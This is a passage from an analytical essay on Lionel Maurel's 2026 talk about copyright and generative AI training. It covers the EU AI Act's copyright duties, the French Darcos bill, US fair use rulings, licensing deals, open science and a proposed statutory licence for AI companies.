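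Emmanuel Maurel replies that a company is responsible for knowing what data it uses, and that the risk of losing in court would encourage it to keep records and sign licences. He has a point when the question is whether a dataset contains a given text, because a provider that has kept its data can search it. A claim based on style is harder for a provider to answer, because a model can pick up a novelist's manner from reviews, quotations and imitations without any copy of her books. Copyright also does not protect style. Emmanuel Maurel presents the bill as second best to full transparency, which only the EU can impose.

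The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. In the National Assembly, the culture committee approved it without changes in June, but the full house did not reach it on 11 June, a day reserved for the bills of a left-wing group. Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the authors' society Scam accused Gabriel Attal, leader of the centrist group EPR, of arranging for the bill to be abandoned with the culture minister's approval.

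The Socialists put the bill on the agenda again for 19 November. According to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026), the committee adopted a compromise amendment the day before, but the far-right Rassemblement National then tabled a series of changes to amendments. Burnod describes this as an attempt to slow the bill down, after an earlier attempt by EPR. Deputies again ran out of time to debate it, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported the next day. If they eventually pass an amended version, it will have to go back to the Senate.

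## What Maurel expects the duties to change

Maurel makes no direct forecast about the two duties, but the course of his Lille talk suggests that he expects little from them. After the slide that lists them, he devotes the rest of the talk to court cases, licensing deals, free licences and the position of researchers. He ends with the idea of a payment set by statute, which neither duty provides for. Several of the facts he relied on have changed since February 2026.

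### When the duties apply

On 6 February 2026, Maurel told his audience that the Act's application had been delayed to 2027 and that the Commission was already proposing amendments, known as the digital omnibus. He was right about the amendments, but 2027 is the wrong date for the copyright duties. The chapter containing Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reprints the amended text. Both duties had therefore applied to providers of new models for six months when he spoke.

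| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Copyright policy and public summary, for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce these duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

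Maurel may have been thinking of the delay the Commission wanted for the high-risk rules, or of the extra time the Act had always given older models. Neither helps a company that launches a model now.

The omnibus became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules and left Article 53 of the Act unchanged. It also amended the article on codes of practice, removing the Commission's option to give a code general validity across the EU. The Code of Practice therefore stays voluntary for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

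Maurel's remark is more accurate as a comment on enforcement, since nobody could fine a provider for ignoring either duty when he spoke. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that since 2 August the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to complain about the provider's copyright policy. Its resources are modest, however. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

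### The fair use bet

According to Maurel, the large AI companies built their models on a "fair use bet". They took every work they could reach, with no preference for open-access or freely licensed ones, and counted on American courts to accept it. He thinks this is especially true of academic publications.

His slide supports the claim with a passage from a lawsuit against OpenAI, in which authors alleged that AI developers had long been interested in pirate libraries such as Library Genesis and Sci-Hub. An allegation proves little by itself, but an American judge has since found that Anthropic built a library of pirated books. The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative*, called the mass use of pirated sources an established fact. None of this shows how many journal articles went into any particular model. Maurel's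 point about academic work is plausible, because Sci-Hub specialises in journal articles, but he offers no direct evidence for it.

Maurel lists three American rulings from 2025. In *Kadrey v Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria found the use highly transformative, meaning it gave the books a new purpose, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to their market. They had no evidence of such harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), and they lost. Maurel correctly records the case as a win for fair use, but authors who can document lost sales might do better before the same judge.

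The thirteen authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that courts had already ruled differently on the question, Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, decided the same week as *Kadrey*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a pirate library was not (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025)). Maurel summarises this as fair use on condition that the source is lawful. But Alsup assessed the training and the library separately, so the pirated source did not in itself make the training unfair. The difference may not matter much to a company's lawyers, since Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies.

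*Thomson Reuters v Ross* had the opposite outcome. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used headnotes from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool, and a trial judge rejected its fair use defence. In autumn 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, confirmed that Ross had infringed copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the dispute as the first on AI training and fair use to reach an appeal court. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

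The companies have therefore not yet won their bet. They have done well in court on training but badly on pirated copies, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that the two rulings of June 2025 leave later cases to be decided on their own facts.

### What the opt-out is worth if fair use wins

Maurel asks what would become of the European opt-out if American courts confirmed that fair use covers generative AI. He also mentions Japan, which already has a very broad exception for training, though not for a model's output. A company could therefore train its models in Japan even if it lost in American courts.

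After an American victory, Article 53 would still require a provider that sells its model in Europe to have a policy that respects opt-outs, because recital 106 extends the duty to models trained abroad. But rightholders would be in a much weaker position. If a company copied a French publisher's reserved novels onto servers in Virginia, an American court would apply fair use, under which the European reservation has no force of its own. A European court might decline to apply EU law. The opt-out would still influence how companies run their crawlers, but rightholders could no longer count on enforcing it in court.

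The European Parliament (2026) wants to close this gap. Its resolution calls for EU copyright law to be interpreted as applying wherever a model was trained, and for models that do not comply to be banned from the EU market. But a recital says the principle of territoriality "must be adapted" to AI training, which suggests that the present rule may not reach that far. The European Commission answered the resolution in July 2026, grouping its replies by paragraph number, and left out the paragraph on models trained abroad.

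### Licensing deals

Maurel observes that some companies turn to contracts while the law is uncertain. He considers this workable but complex and potentially costly. He cites a multi-year partnership between *Le Monde* and OpenAI, and also quotes a report that OpenAI refused to negotiate a general agreement with 220 French press publishers, who own 800 titles. A large newspaper can get a deal by itself, but an AI company has little reason to bargain with hundreds of small ones.

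Maurel does not connect these deals to the AI Act, but the copyright policy that the Act requires could affect them. If the general mining exception covers training, an owner who opts out can sell a licence, and a provider that has to respect the opt-out has a reason to buy one. Fair use weakens that reason, because training that qualifies needs no licence. Judge Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books, and a used paperback costs far less than a licence.

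Maurel lists Cambridge, Wiley, Taylor & Francis, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, De Gruyter Brill and Sage as academic publishers that have signed agreements with AI companies. He adds that academic publishers have kept a low profile in the lawsuits and asks whether this is a coincidence. A publisher has an obvious motive not to sue its customers, but Maurel gives no evidence of any understanding not to sue.

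He is equally wary of the AI tools that publishers such as Elsevier offer to universities. Researchers supplied the articles for free, so their institutions may be paying for products built on the researchers' own work. He asks, apparently with irony, whether this is a fairer way to organise reciprocity. The public summary reveals little about these arrangements because it need not name the publishers.

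Politicians have proposed ways to make contracts easier to reach. The European Parliament asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual authors and small firms. It also wants the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, to support the process. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government has asked the Commission to study the use of a trusted third party, mediation or arbitration. These measures could lower the cost of reaching a deal, but none would oblige an AI company to sign one if it thinks it can lawfully use the works for free.

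### The open science dilemma

French research policy favours the greatest possible openness. It includes the national research agency's CC BY rule and a strategy of encouraging authors to keep their rights instead of signing them over to journals. Maurel thinks AI has put universities in an "infernal dilemma". Retreating from openness strengthens the large publishers, which become unavoidable intermediaries for AI companies, while leaving articles open strengthens the AI companies and contributes to an unequal system in which others capture the value. He describes both as forms of extraction, and asks whether universities have to choose at all or should let researchers decide.

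Closing access may achieve less than the dilemma implies. If AI companies took paywalled articles from pirate libraries, as Maurel suspects, the paywalls did not protect those articles and mostly kept out readers who respected them. Publishers could still sell convenient, lawful access to companies that want to avoid a settlement like Anthropic's, so he is probably right about who would benefit. But changing the access policy cannot remove the copies that companies already hold.

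The duty to respect opt-outs does not let researchers who publish under CC BY prevent commercial training on their work. Suppose a biologist deposits an article in HAL under CC BY, keeps her rights and opts out of mining. The article then falls outside the general exception, but her licence still permits commercial copying, so at best she gains a claim to be credited. To refuse commercial training, she would have to publish her next article under a more restrictive licence, which would also restrict other commercial uses that she might welcome. An opt-out only lets her refuse, but Maurel wants reciprocity, some return to the people and institutions that produced the work.

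The summary might list HAL's domain among a provider's main sources. Universities could cite the listing in a public debate about what AI companies owe to research, but it would not entitle them to payment.

Maurel also looks at attempts to write new licences for the AI era. He admires their inventiveness but has little hope that they can regulate anything, and thinks they reflect a certain unease among supporters of free licences. Like those of CC BY, their conditions do not bind a company that can rely on fair use or the European mining exception. In his words, if the AI giants win on fair use, they "won't even need free licences any more".

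Maurel also mentions another approach, linking to an article about Wikipedia's paid interface for AI companies and asking whether the web is splitting into one for humans and one for machines. Charging for fast, reliable bulk access can work even where copying is legal, because the customer pays for a service. Wikipedia can attempt this because so many companies want its content. A small university archive would have much less bargaining power, and would also have to block crawlers from companies that preferred not to pay.

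### A legal licence

On his last slide, Maurel proposes a legal licence as another way to organise reciprocity. The law would give AI companies a general permission to use protected works in return for a flat payment. He points out that such systems have helped the law absorb technical change before, as with music on the radio, and that China has considered collective or legal licences for AI. The idea is close to the annual fee for platforms that he found reasonable in 2019.

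A legal licence is particularly attractive for open science because, as Maurel notes, it would pass "over" existing licences and leave them intact. The biologist could keep her article under CC BY and other researchers could keep using it for free, while the statute would require AI companies to pay. Universities would no longer have to close access to get something back.

Some groups on both sides of the dispute have asked for something similar. The 220 press publishers in Maurel's example wanted a legal licence under which they would be paid when AI systems use their content in answers. France Digitale, an association of start-ups, proposed one that would collect money automatically from AI software, according to musiquesactuelles.fr. A small AI company could find a single predictable payment easier to manage than hundreds of negotiations or the risk of a lawsuit.

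Maurel leaves open who would get the money, and singles out academic work as a difficult case. A music society can divide fees using radio stations' reports of which songs they played. No comparable record exists for a model trained on billions of pages, and the public summary is too coarse to serve as one. Under an equal split, a levy that raised €100 million a year for 50 million works would pay €2 a year for each work, perhaps less than the cost of finding its owner.

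With a journal article, it is also unclear who deserves the payment. The author usually wrote it without expecting royalties, a university paid her salary, a public agency may have funded the experiments, and a publisher may own the copyright. If the money went to copyright owners, authors who had kept their rights would receive some of it, but much would go to the large publishers that Maurel does not want to strengthen. Legislators could instead direct the money to a common fund for archives and other shared research infrastructure, but they would then have to explain to novelists why academics' money was treated differently from theirs.

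Five weeks after the Lille talk, the European Parliament opposed the idea in a resolution adopted by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to CEPIC's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*. Parliament asked the Commission to look for a way to pay rightholders immediately for past uses, but opposed any framework that would give AI companies a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. In its view, negotiations should determine what the content is worth, and rightholders must remain free to refuse.

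A legislator could meet the first objection by tying the payment to each company's revenue. The second is harder to meet, because a legal licence replaces the owner's consent with a right to be paid. A novelist who has opted out would lose her veto, while one who has never opted out would gain an income where she may now receive nothing when a company trains on her books under the general exception. The law could limit the licence to works whose owners have not opted out, which would preserve the veto but bring back the problem of detecting and enforcing opt-outs.

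The resolution does not bind the European Commission, and the Commission's reply neither accepts nor rules out a flat-rate licence. The Commission promises only to "explore the need for new measures" to help parties agree on licences, with payment that respects the market value of the works. That wording is closer to the Parliament's preference for negotiation than to a single rate set by law.

Earlier in his talk, Maurel remarked that people were insistently calling for legislation on AI although the EU had already adopted several texts in recent years. His own proposal is in tension with that remark, because it would also need new legislation. This would probably have to be at EU level, since France could not add its own exception to those that EU law allows. The Commission is preparing a review of the 2019 Directive, in which it will examine whether the mining exceptions still suit present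 conditions.
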